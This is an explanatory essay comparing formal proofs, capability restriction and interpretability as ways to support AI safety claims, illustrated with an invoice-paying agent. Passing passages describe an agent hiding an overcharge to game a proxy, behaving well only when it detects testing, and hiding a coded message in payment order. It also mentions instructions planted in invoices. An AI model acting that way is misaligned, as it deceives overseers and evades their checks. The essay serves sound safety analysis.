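# Proving AI systems safe, restricting what they can do, and reading their internals: three approaches to safety compared

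## Stating a safety claim and the three ways to support it

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes have to show that a system will not cause a particular harm. They can support such a claim in three main ways. The first is to prove mathematically that the system has a certain property. The second is to restrict what the system can affect, so that its errors do little damage whatever their cause. The third is to study the system's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour, a field called *interpretability*.

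Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a mathematical function containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers run a training procedure that adjusts these numbers until the outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. Because developers don't write the network's rules themselves, nobody can tell how it will behave on a new input just by looking at the numbers. A *model* is the trained network without the software around it. A language model on its own can only take in text and produce text. An *agent* is a model together with the software that lets it take actions, such as reading files or sending payments. That software looks for a recognisable request in the model's output and carries it out. The fixed list of actions it will carry out is the *action interface*.

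Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its invoices. Each day the agent reads what has come in, pays 1,000 invoices and writes a short report for its manager. One possible harm is a payment to an account not on the company's list of approved suppliers. Another is a report that misleads the manager, for instance by describing an overcharge as a routine price rise. Either could come from an ordinary mistake, a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice, or a model whose training left it with aims the company does not share.

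The two harms need different kinds of check. "Pays only listed accounts" is a *boundary property*, meaning that a program can check it from the agent's actions and their arguments alone (arguments are details such as the amount and the account number). "Does not mislead" is a *content property*. It depends on what an output means, so someone has to read the report, know the facts and judge what the manager will take from it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) makes this distinction and treats the most serious agent failures as violations of boundary properties, including irreversible financial actions, destructive changes to files and the copying of a model out of its developer's control. Truthfulness and non-deception are content properties. The division is less clean in practice, because a misleading report could persuade the manager to add a fraudster's account to the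 list, and the agent would then pay it without breaking the boundary property.

To prove anything, the company first needs a *safety specification*, a precise statement in a formal language of which behaviour or effects are acceptable. For the payments, the specification is: for every payment p sent at time t, account(p) ∈ L(t), where L(t) is the list at time t. A specification for the report is much harder to write.

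A proof is a chain of steps that ends in the claim, with each step following logically from the ones before. It covers all cases at once, just as a school proof that two even numbers have an even sum covers every pair without trying any. Proofs about software are long and people make mistakes in them, so engineers prefer a *machine-checked proof*, written so that a small, trusted program can check every step. Even then, the guarantee can fail if a clerk typed a wrong account into the list or the checking program has a bug. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but is not itself proved.

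### Where the safeguard acts, and how strong the evidence is

A safety claim states where a safeguard acts and how strong the evidence for it is, and these two parts vary independently. The safeguard can act on the model, in the software that carries out the model's actions, or in the world, where those actions take effect. The evidence may cover only tested cases, give a probability over a stated range of inputs, or cover every possible case. The grid below shows all nine combinations for the payment harm, with invented figures.

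| Where it acts | Tested cases | A probability over stated inputs | Every possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model named a listed account on each of 1,000 test invoices. | On invoices like last year's, the model names an unlisted account at most 3 times in 1,000. | For every invoice in a precisely defined set, the model names a listed account. |
| The software | The payment program refused all 200 unlisted accounts that testers tried. | On requests like last month's, the program lets through at most 1 unlisted account in 10,000. | Whatever the model requests, the program pays listed accounts only. |
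| The world | The bank reversed all 20 trial payments. | In a year like the last one, the bank fails to reverse at most 1 bad payment in 100. | Under a stated description of the bank's rules, no sequence of requests moves more than $50,000 a day. |

A vendor who tells the company only that all payments "go through a filter" has identified a row of the table but not a column. A vendor who advertises 99.7% accuracy without saying on which invoices has not fully specified a column either. Even in the right-hand column, "every" covers only the members of a set that a person wrote down.

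The middle column contains two kinds of bound on a failure rate, which are easy to confuse. A *sound bound* is a calculated limit that the true rate cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. A statistical bound is estimated from a sample and can be wrong even when its assumptions hold, because the sample may happen to contain unusually few failures.

Moon and Varshney use a similar layout, with two places where a method can act (the AI itself and the software layer between it and the outside world) and three strengths (empirical, distributional and universal). Each strength covers all the scenarios that the weaker ones cover. Moon and Varshney rate interpretability as empirical and hold that no method acting on the AI itself gets beyond the distributional level. That limit applies only to the methods they list, and their table has no row for mathematical proofs about networks, which cover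 every input in a stated set.

In this layout, proof is the right-hand column, and engineers can aim for it in any row: the network, the software, or effects in the world. Moon and Varshney aim for proof about the software of a small agent framework, while Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, aim for proof about effects in the world. That requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. Any such guarantee also needs a *verifier*, the program or procedure that establishes whether the system meets its specification, and with what certainty.

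Restriction is a choice of row, because it acts on the software or the world and leaves the model unchanged. One common form is *isolation*, running a system so that it can reach only chosen files, networks, devices and people. The strength of the evidence has to be judged case by case. Moon and Varshney put ordinary isolation software at the empirical level because engineers audit it in operation rather than prove it correct.

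Interpretability, like proofs about networks, examines the model itself, but it usually yields the same kind of evidence as testing. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside the network that appears whenever an invoice names an unlisted account, and that seems to stop the payment. They will have checked this on only several hundred invoices, so their evidence still belongs in the left-hand column. But they now know something about how the network reaches its decision, so they can ask what would keep the pattern from appearing, which they could not have learned to ask from a thousand correct payments alone.

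Dalrymple and colleagues describe a possible way to get stronger bounds. If two redundant safety components each fail at most once in 1,000 cases, and fail independently, they fail together at most once in a million. They suggest that interpretability might allow a similar calculation inside a single network, by breaking it into parts. Independence is likely to be the difficulty, since the parts of one network learned together from the same data.

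Much of this contrast goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) divided the ways to control an advanced AI into two families, motivation selection and capability control. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* explains that the first tries to influence what the AI wants to do and the second what it can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes from a reading group on the book, lists the main forms of capability control as boxing (minimising contact with the outside world), incentives, stunting (limiting the AI's abilities or information) and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown). Bostrom turned to these families because he thought observing good behaviour was not enough.

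Today's restriction methods descend from capability control. Interpretability fits Bostrom's division less well. According to a summary of the chapter on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), one of his tripwires monitors the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, so he classed a use of interpretability as capability control. Proof appears in neither category, which makes sense if it is a strength of evidence rather than a kind of safeguard.

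Restriction also prevents one of the two harms better than the other. An invoice agent that could only answer questions could no longer pay anyone, but it could still write a misleading report. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, studied an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even with that restriction.

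### What testing alone can show

Suppose the company has none of these safeguards and simply watches the agent pay 1,000 test invoices, all to listed accounts. Let p be the probability that any one payment goes to an unlisted account, and let the payments be independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the next. The chance of n clean payments in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a clean run a 5% chance solves

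(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug safety specialists rely on it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that a side effect's absence from a trial does not show that the drug is free of it. For the invoice agent, 1,000 clean payments give an upper bound of 3 bad payments in 1,000. At 1,000 payments a day, that rate would mean three bad payments a day, or about 1,100 a year. The true rate may well be zero, but the test does not justify a lower bound.

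Establishing a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. The agent would need more than eight years to make that many payments, and even then the company could not exclude one bad payment every 1,000 days. Higher confidence requires more trials. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives 4.61 million tests for the same rate at 99%. That paper conjectures that many embedded programs are small enough for engineers to run millions of tests easily. An agent is harder to test. Computers can run the tests in parallel, but the company must also find three million realistic invoices, and an archive that goes back eight years will contain many from suppliers it no longer uses.

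It is easy to claim slightly too much from such numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, which may lead one to conclude that it "probably" fails less than once in a million miles. If each mile counts as an independent trial, we can be about 63% confident in that conclusion. To reach 95%, the car would need to drive three million miles without an intervention.

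Everything so far assumes that no test failed. With one failure in n trials, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n. A tester who discards each run that contains a failure and starts again has no valid bound. If the true failure rate is 3 in 1,000, a single run of 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of containing no failures, but the chance of getting at least one such run in twenty is about 64%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a more careful stopping rule. The tester draws inputs independently from one distribution, records the failures, and updates an upper bound on the probability of a failure of a kind not yet seen. Testing stops when the bound falls below a threshold chosen in advance, and the method controls the chance of stopping too early.

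A statistical bound also requires the number of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. A 0% result reported without the number of trials supports no bound, and it may have been rounded. Some of the published counts are of tasks attempted several times each (up to 30 in Anthropic's case), so they can't be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials.

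The bound assumes that the trials are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the 1,000 test invoices came from ten suppliers, each with its own template, and the agent treats all invoices on a template alike, the company has run closer to ten trials than 1,000, and the bound is about 26%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives what a cautious assessor can conclude when trials may be correlated. Supporting the claim with clean results alone may take an infeasible amount of testing, so the assessor needs other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for those results. A few early failures can even help, because the successes that follow show that the trials are not perfectly correlated.

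The tester also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever zero events are reported. Payment failures are easy to detect because a program can compare every account with the list. But a tester who is fooled by a misleading report counts it as a clean trial, so the bound for the content harm may be worthless even if n is large.

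The assumption most likely to fail is that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and a safety record from before the change might no longer apply. Fraudsters are a worse problem, because they choose their inputs. A flaw that shows up on one ordinary invoice in ten million will show up on every invoice from a person who has found it. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users got round its safety precautions within a day. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical certificates for agents on multi-step tasks, similarly warns that the certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that their main risk is that people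 will read them as unconditional.

The model itself can also make the two distributions differ. If a round amount or a nonexistent supplier lets it distinguish test invoices from real ones, it may behave well in testing but not in use. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this hard to rule out with any empirical evaluation. Testing the model on three million more invoices with the same signs would not rule it out.

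## Writing down what is to be proved

Before anyone can prove that the invoice agent will do no harm, someone has to write down what counts as harm and how the agent's outputs could lead to it. Dalrymple and colleagues call methods that start this way *guaranteed safe AI*. Under their definition, a system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must establish, for instance by a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

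The definition places no condition on the AI model, so the model can be a network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs are acceptable.

The company needs a world model because it cares about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only check how the agent's outputs depend on its inputs, such as which account it names for a given invoice. Suppose a fraudster has taken over a supplier's bank account. The agent reads a genuine invoice, names the account listed on it and sends the money to the fraudster. To rule that out, the company would have to describe who controls which accounts, how banks settle payments and how long it has to reverse a payment.

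### Grading the three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if engineers managed to build it. In the table, a "black box" is a system whose workings nobody can inspect, and a causal model is one that can predict the effects of an intervention.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
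| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Plain language, which a black-box AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from a template |
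| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | An automated search for failures that sees only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts, all audited by people | A search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
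| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, combined with the use of internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a formula for how much the search has covered so far |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues count verifiers at levels 8, 9 and 10 as giving strong guarantees. When a search at level 8 stops, people can tell how much it has missed. They can't at level 6 or 7, even though the search would eventually reach every input if it could run forever. Level 10 is stricter than necessary for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no human could follow.

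Dalrymple and colleagues judge world models and specifications by the same test, which is whether the approach could support a high-assurance quantitative guarantee. They also keep a middle category for approaches that come close or might qualify depending on the details. The definition alone excludes the bottom of both scales, because a company with no world model has not covered the relevant effects, and the intuitions of a panel of judges are not a mathematical description.

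Neither the bottom nor the top level for world models contains a world model. At level 0, engineers have made assumptions about the world without writing them down, while at level 5 they need no assumptions because the specification must hold whatever the world is like. The rule "Pays only listed accounts" comes close to level 5, because whether an account is on the list depends on the company's own software and not on the bank, the suppliers or the economy. The company can therefore require the rule to hold in every possible world in which its computers work as designed. Engineers can also mix levels within one system, for example by using rigorous models of the equipment and weaker ones of the people who use it.

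When a system works in a known or controllable setting, engineers can write the world model by hand, as they have done for aircraft controllers. An accountant could write out the bank's rules on settling and reversing payments in a similar way, but nobody could do this for the behaviour of suppliers, fraudsters and managers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could draft such descriptions as readable programs for people to audit, or that a learning system could infer many candidate models from data and keep a probability for each. Keeping several candidates matters because machine-learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations their training data did not cover.

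### A specification for each harm

The payment specification from earlier, account(p) ∈ L(t) for every payment p sent at time t, leaves the list itself unprotected. A second line repairs this:

for every change c to L, author(c) ∈ S,

where S is the set of staff who may edit the list, and the agent is not in S. Other gaps remain. An agent that pays one invoice forty times into a listed account meets both lines, so the company adds a rule that it pays each invoice number at most once. An agent that never pays anybody meets all three lines. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the approach, deals with this by stating performance separately from safety. The verifier then has to show that the system reaches a goal, such as paying each valid invoice by its due date, while avoiding the forbidden states.

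Each gap in the payment specification has a repair that a programmer could write in an afternoon. The report is different. A first attempt might be:

for every report r and every statement q in Q, if q is false, then C(q | r) ≤ C(q).

Here Q is a list of statements that matter to the manager, C(q) is the manager's confidence in q before reading report r, and C(q | r) is the confidence afterwards. In words, no report may make the manager more confident in something false.

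Someone has to write Q, and they may leave out the statement that matters most. C describes the manager's state of mind. Even if the company had both, the formula would still rule out some honest reports. Suppose a supplier has charged correct prices for ten years, but this month adds an overcharge disguised so well that the agent has no way of knowing about it. The agent does nothing wrong by truthfully reporting the ten good years, but its report makes the manager more confident that this month's invoice is correct when it isn't.

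The obvious fix is to forbid only false statements that the agent believes are false. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the same approach for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Judging the advice by its results requires a very detailed world model, because the results depend on many facts about the person who takes it. Judging it by what the chatbot believes requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box network, which is difficult. They add that "harm" is vague, with disputed edge cases, and that a rule against lying runs into similar problems. "Overcharge" is vague too. If a supplier's costs rose 4% and its prices rose 9%, two accountants could disagree about whether to report an overcharge or a price rise.

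Andrew Dickson reaches the same conclusion about misinformation in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, and a developer can't know in advance who will read a chatbot's answer, so it isn't clear whose mind the world model should represent. The specification fails even for the invoice agent, which is an easier case because it has one known reader.

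### Proxies, learned rules and conservative rules

When a property is too hard to define, engineers often use a *proxy*, something easier to measure that usually accompanies it. For the report, the company might require that every figure match the accounts and that every price change above 5% appear somewhere in the text. If an honest clerk wrote the report, passing these checks probably means that it informs its readers. But an agent that gains from hiding an overcharge can also pass, by listing 400 price changes with the overcharge at number 312.

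This is an example of Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system under it is good at planning, since a strong optimiser will find the cases where the proxy differs from the real aim. They also require that a system be able, at least in principle, to satisfy its specification completely. Once it has done so, it gains nothing from further optimisation, which a score without an upper limit would always reward.

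The company could also try to learn the rule from the manager's behaviour, such as which past reports the manager approved. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data do not uniquely identify a person's preferences. Suppose the manager approved accurate reports in years when the accurate news was good. Those approvals fit a preference for accuracy and a preference for good news equally well. The learned rule is usually another network that nobody can read, so an auditor might not be able to tell which preference it had learned.

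A *conservative specification* avoids the difficult concept by forbidding more than necessary. Meeting it is enough for safety, but a system can violate it and still be safe. For example, the company could ban free text and make the report a table of all the day's payments, generated by a fixed program and sorted by size of price change. The agent then can't describe an overcharge as routine, but the manager loses the explanations that made the agent's report worth reading and has to notice the overcharge unaided.

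Sometimes the company can write the specification for a different part of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can formally define when a self-driving car's camera software has recognised a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define what it means for the whole car not to hit anything. Similarly, the company can state which accounts may receive money without a formal definition of reading an invoice correctly.

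### People as a set of possible behaviours

A world model for the invoice agent has to include the manager, who can approve payments and ask staff to change the list. An accurate model of a person would itself be an extremely capable AI system that nobody could read. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest modelling people by *nondeterminism*. The world model gives a set of things the manager might do, without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them.

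Suppose the set contains approving a request, refusing it, ignoring it and adding any account to the list. The verifier can still prove that the agent pays only listed accounts, but not that fraudsters get nothing, because the set allows the manager to add a fraudster's account. The failed proof shows the company which step to strengthen. If every new account needs a second signature, and the world model includes the assumption that at most one of the two signatories makes a mistake, the proof may succeed. The company would then have a guarantee that depends on that assumption, which somebody can check.

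Ammann calls this kind of model a sound over-approximation. Its claims are true but not exact, for example that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The method works badly for the report. If the set of possible managers is wide enough to be certainly correct, it includes one who misunderstands everything, and then no report meets the specification. Excluding that manager requires a claim about how people read, which the method was meant to avoid.

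### When the world model is wrong

A proof relative to a world model applies to the real world only as far as the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose a verifier has proved that the system meets its specification over n steps, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. Then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

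(1 − e)ⁿ.

To avoid an error over n steps, the model has to be right at every step, and each step multiplies the probability of no error so far by at least 1 − e.

Take e to be one in a million and treat each payment as a step. Over one day, with 1,000 payments, the guarantee holds with probability at least 99.9%. Over a year, with 365,000 payments, the figure is

(1 − 0.000001)³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.69,

or about 69%. After two years it is 48%. To have 99% for a full year, the company needs a world model that is wrong at most once in about 36 million payments.

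These are lower limits. The true probability of meeting the specification could be much higher, because most errors in the world model will be harmless, such as a payment that settles on Tuesday when the model predicted Monday. The formula also requires e to be the chance of an error at a given step when there have been no earlier errors. If the company knows only that each step, taken alone, has an error rate of at most e, the lower limit falls to 1 − ne, which is 63.5% for the year.

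The company still has to find e, probably by comparing the world model's predictions with what happened. By the rule of three, it would need almost 110 million correct predictions to support an error rate of one in 36 million, or about 300 years of payments at the agent's pace. But the world model describes banks and suppliers, so the company can also check it against other companies' payments and those that human clerks made before the agent existed. No such records exist for testing the agent itself. Old payments may be a poor guide, though, because the agent's arrival may change how the world behaves, for instance by attracting a new kind of fraud. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that powerful AI will create situations without precedent.

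They also recommend checking the world model during operation. If observations stop matching its predictions, the system hands over to a simpler, trusted backup. Another option is to approve the system only for a short period and verify it again before the next. This helps if somebody checks the world model between periods and catches errors before they do damage. Short periods alone don't help, because 365 daily guarantees of 99.9% multiply to 69% for the year.

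### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues drew on an earlier and bolder proposal, *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). Tegmark and Omohundro observe that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check a proof. People could therefore use the work of an AI system they don't trust, as long as the system supplies a proof with each piece.

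Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal uses *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a machine-checked proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. They want hardware that runs only such programs. They extend the idea to physical devices through what they call *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware checks a request against a formal specification before the device acts. Further contracts would govern who may change the existing ones, for example by fixing a voting procedure. For the invoice agent, a payment terminal would hold the approved list and transmit a payment order only if it arrived with a valid proof of compliance.

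They illustrate the proposal with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. Proof requirements could stop the group at several points. The design software would release only designs that were proven safe for humans. The chips in data centres would run only certified AI programs, and chip factories would sell only chips that checked for certification. DNA synthesizers and drones would also require proofs before operating.

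Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing such code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They expect AI to take over the proving, but they want people to remain responsible for the specification, with AI helping to find omissions. They expect the finished programs to be ordinary code because they consider neural networks too messy inside to verify. Networks would discover the knowledge and other tools would turn it into code, an approach Tegmark (2025) was still pursuing in *Provably Safe AI*. They admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify and suggest starting with problems that are easier to specify, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

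The DNA synthesizer has become the main test case in the argument over this proposal, and the two sides have often had different specifications in mind. The narrowest specification allows only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply to critics, wrote that this was what he and Tegmark had meant. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences and a way to recognise variants. In the same paper, they also describe an agent that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. This needs a world model of how molecules cause disease.

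Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, read the proposal as asking machines to prove DNA safe for humans, and said this would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. His reading was fair, since Tegmark and Omohundro's paper does refer to designs "provably safe for humans". His objection does not rule out the approved list, which is the biological equivalent of the company's list of accounts, but the board must still decide, without a proof, which sequences are safe.

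### Objections to the world model, and the replies

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would not address the other 80%.

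Ammann accepts that every guarantee concerns a model and that no model is perfect. She replies that Dickson offers a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a verifier can prove that the chance of some event is at most 1%, relative to a world model that includes its own uncertainty. She adds that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can check them. Her reply answers the charge that such guarantees are meaningless. It does not show that anyone can build a world model good enough to yield a useful number, and the Mars example suggests that engineers with large budgets have so far proved things mostly about software.

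Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the starting data. He says that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

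Ammann answers that only exact predictions need this much detail. To guarantee that a virus can't infect anyone, she proposes checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect. This test is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It makes the problem far smaller, though she grants that the full defence system she builds on it is beyond current capabilities. Because it checks only for viral entry, it would also miss the sequences Dickson mentions, which someone inserts directly into human DNA with gene-editing tools.

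Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone who doubted that the AI system was safe must now trust that the world model matches reality. He would rather put the effort into asking directly which harms are likely and what would prevent them. He also calls the weights of modern networks, the adjustable numbers inside them, "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but replies that the guarantees she has in mind don't depend on reasoning about them. On whether moving the problem helps, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Moving the problem is worthwhile if the world model is easier to understand than the network, which is true of a model of bank transfers but probably not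 of a model of a manager's beliefs.

A clever system could also hide something in an output that passes every check. For example, an agent that may pay the day's invoices in any order could use the order to send a coded message. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. The company can come close to this for payments by fixing their order and timing, but not for the report, because the same facts can be written up in many acceptable ways.

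A proof may also not apply to the machine the buyer has. Dickson points out that a buyer can't see whether the circuits match the ones in the proof or whether someone has added a back door, and that a user of an online chatbot can't tell which system is answering. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that people must then trust that no one has tampered with the hardware, which makes the hardware part of the trusted base.

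Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but much less with world models and specifications, where he thinks the hardest problems are. He thinks only systems far beyond human ability would give major help there, and by then it would be too late. Ammann expects help sooner, from AI assistants that suggest parts of a world model or produce counterexamples for a person to consider. She doesn't want to automate the modelling fully, because an error or deliberate flaw introduced by the assistant would become part of the assumptions that everything else depends on. Her evidence in 2025 was mainly progress in coding and mathematics, so it was more relevant to proofs than to models of people or diseases.

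In a brief reply in the comments, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when discussing feasibility, but speak of rigorous guarantees for near-future AI when explaining why the approach matters. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also argued that monitoring the world model during operation would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That argument seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on a condition and the monitor checks whether the condition still holds. The complaint about scope is harder to answer. Ammann had already conceded that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. By her criteria, it suits the invoice agent's payments but not its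 report.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the first director of the programme, which began in 2024. It aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs before they take effect. One part of the programme would create the languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. Another would give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. A third would try out the gatekeeper on problems in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

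In November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would soon arrive without it, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no team. The programme widened its work on tools instead. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a possible first demonstration, to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control that now run over the open internet.

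Ammann has since become programme director, and her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives a second reason for the change. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the tools, which should let large numbers of AI agents write models, code and proofs while people review what matters. The programme is starting with applications in cybersecurity and hopes to extend them to physical systems such as energy and transport before it ends in late 2027. As of May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools and still had some to allocate for applications.

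ARIA is now looking for teams to build security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each finished system to find weaknesses. Applicants must state their assumptions and the kind of attacker they have in mind, which together amount to a small world model.

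ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and to international politics, and does not say that modelling the physical world proved too hard. But its first applications are now in the area where Dickson thought formal methods already worked. In her thesis, Ammann also gives the specification more weight than before. She writes that as AI takes over the proving, people increasingly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, and need to understand and audit these most carefully.

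## Proving a property of the neural network

Researchers have written verifiers that can prove narrow properties of small neural networks. A verifier takes a trained network and a set of inputs and proves that the output is acceptable for every input in the set. The set is usually infinite, so the verifier calculates with whole ranges of values at once instead of trying the inputs one by one. Hatfield-Dodds called a network's weights intractable to reason about, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to keep networks out of the finished system for a similar reason. Their view is too pessimistic for these small networks and narrow properties.

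*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out the problem in its usual form. A network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Let X be the set of inputs and S the set of unacceptable outputs. The verifier has to show that

f(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

For the invoice agent, X might contain every scan in which each pixel's brightness differs by at most 1% from the same pixel in one particular invoice, and S might contain every output that names a different account. This kind of property is called *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer.

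### Bounds and case splitting

A typical network consists of layers of small units. Each unit adds up numbers from the layer before, with a weight on each, and many units then replace a negative total with zero. This last step, max(0, z), is called a ReLU. A network with only two of them is enough to show how the proofs work. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, its hidden units are

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

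and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. The claim to prove is that y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, computes a lower and upper bound for each quantity. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim. The claim is true because the output is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which never exceeds 1. For the output to reach 2, both hidden units would have to equal 1 at once, but h₁ = 1 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while h₂ = 1 requires the opposite. Interval arithmetic can't rule this case out because it computes a separate range for each unit without tracking how the units are related.

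One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is at most zero, so h₂ = 0 and y = h₁ ≤ 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 1. Every input falls under at least one case, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

Another remedy is to track how the units depend on the inputs. Let z = x₁ − x₂. Between z = −1 and z = 1, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 and, by the same reasoning, h₂ ≤ (−z + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels z and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. Many current verifiers use straight-line bounds like these. Others use *zonotopes*, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as sets of quantities that all depend on the same few underlying variables.

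Whatever shapes a verifier uses, the new shape after each operation must contain every value that the network could produce from the old one (*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, 2026). If the final shape contains no unacceptable output, the network can't produce one. If it does contain one, the network may still be safe, because the shape can include outputs that the network never produces. The verifier then has to tighten the bounds or split the problem into cases.

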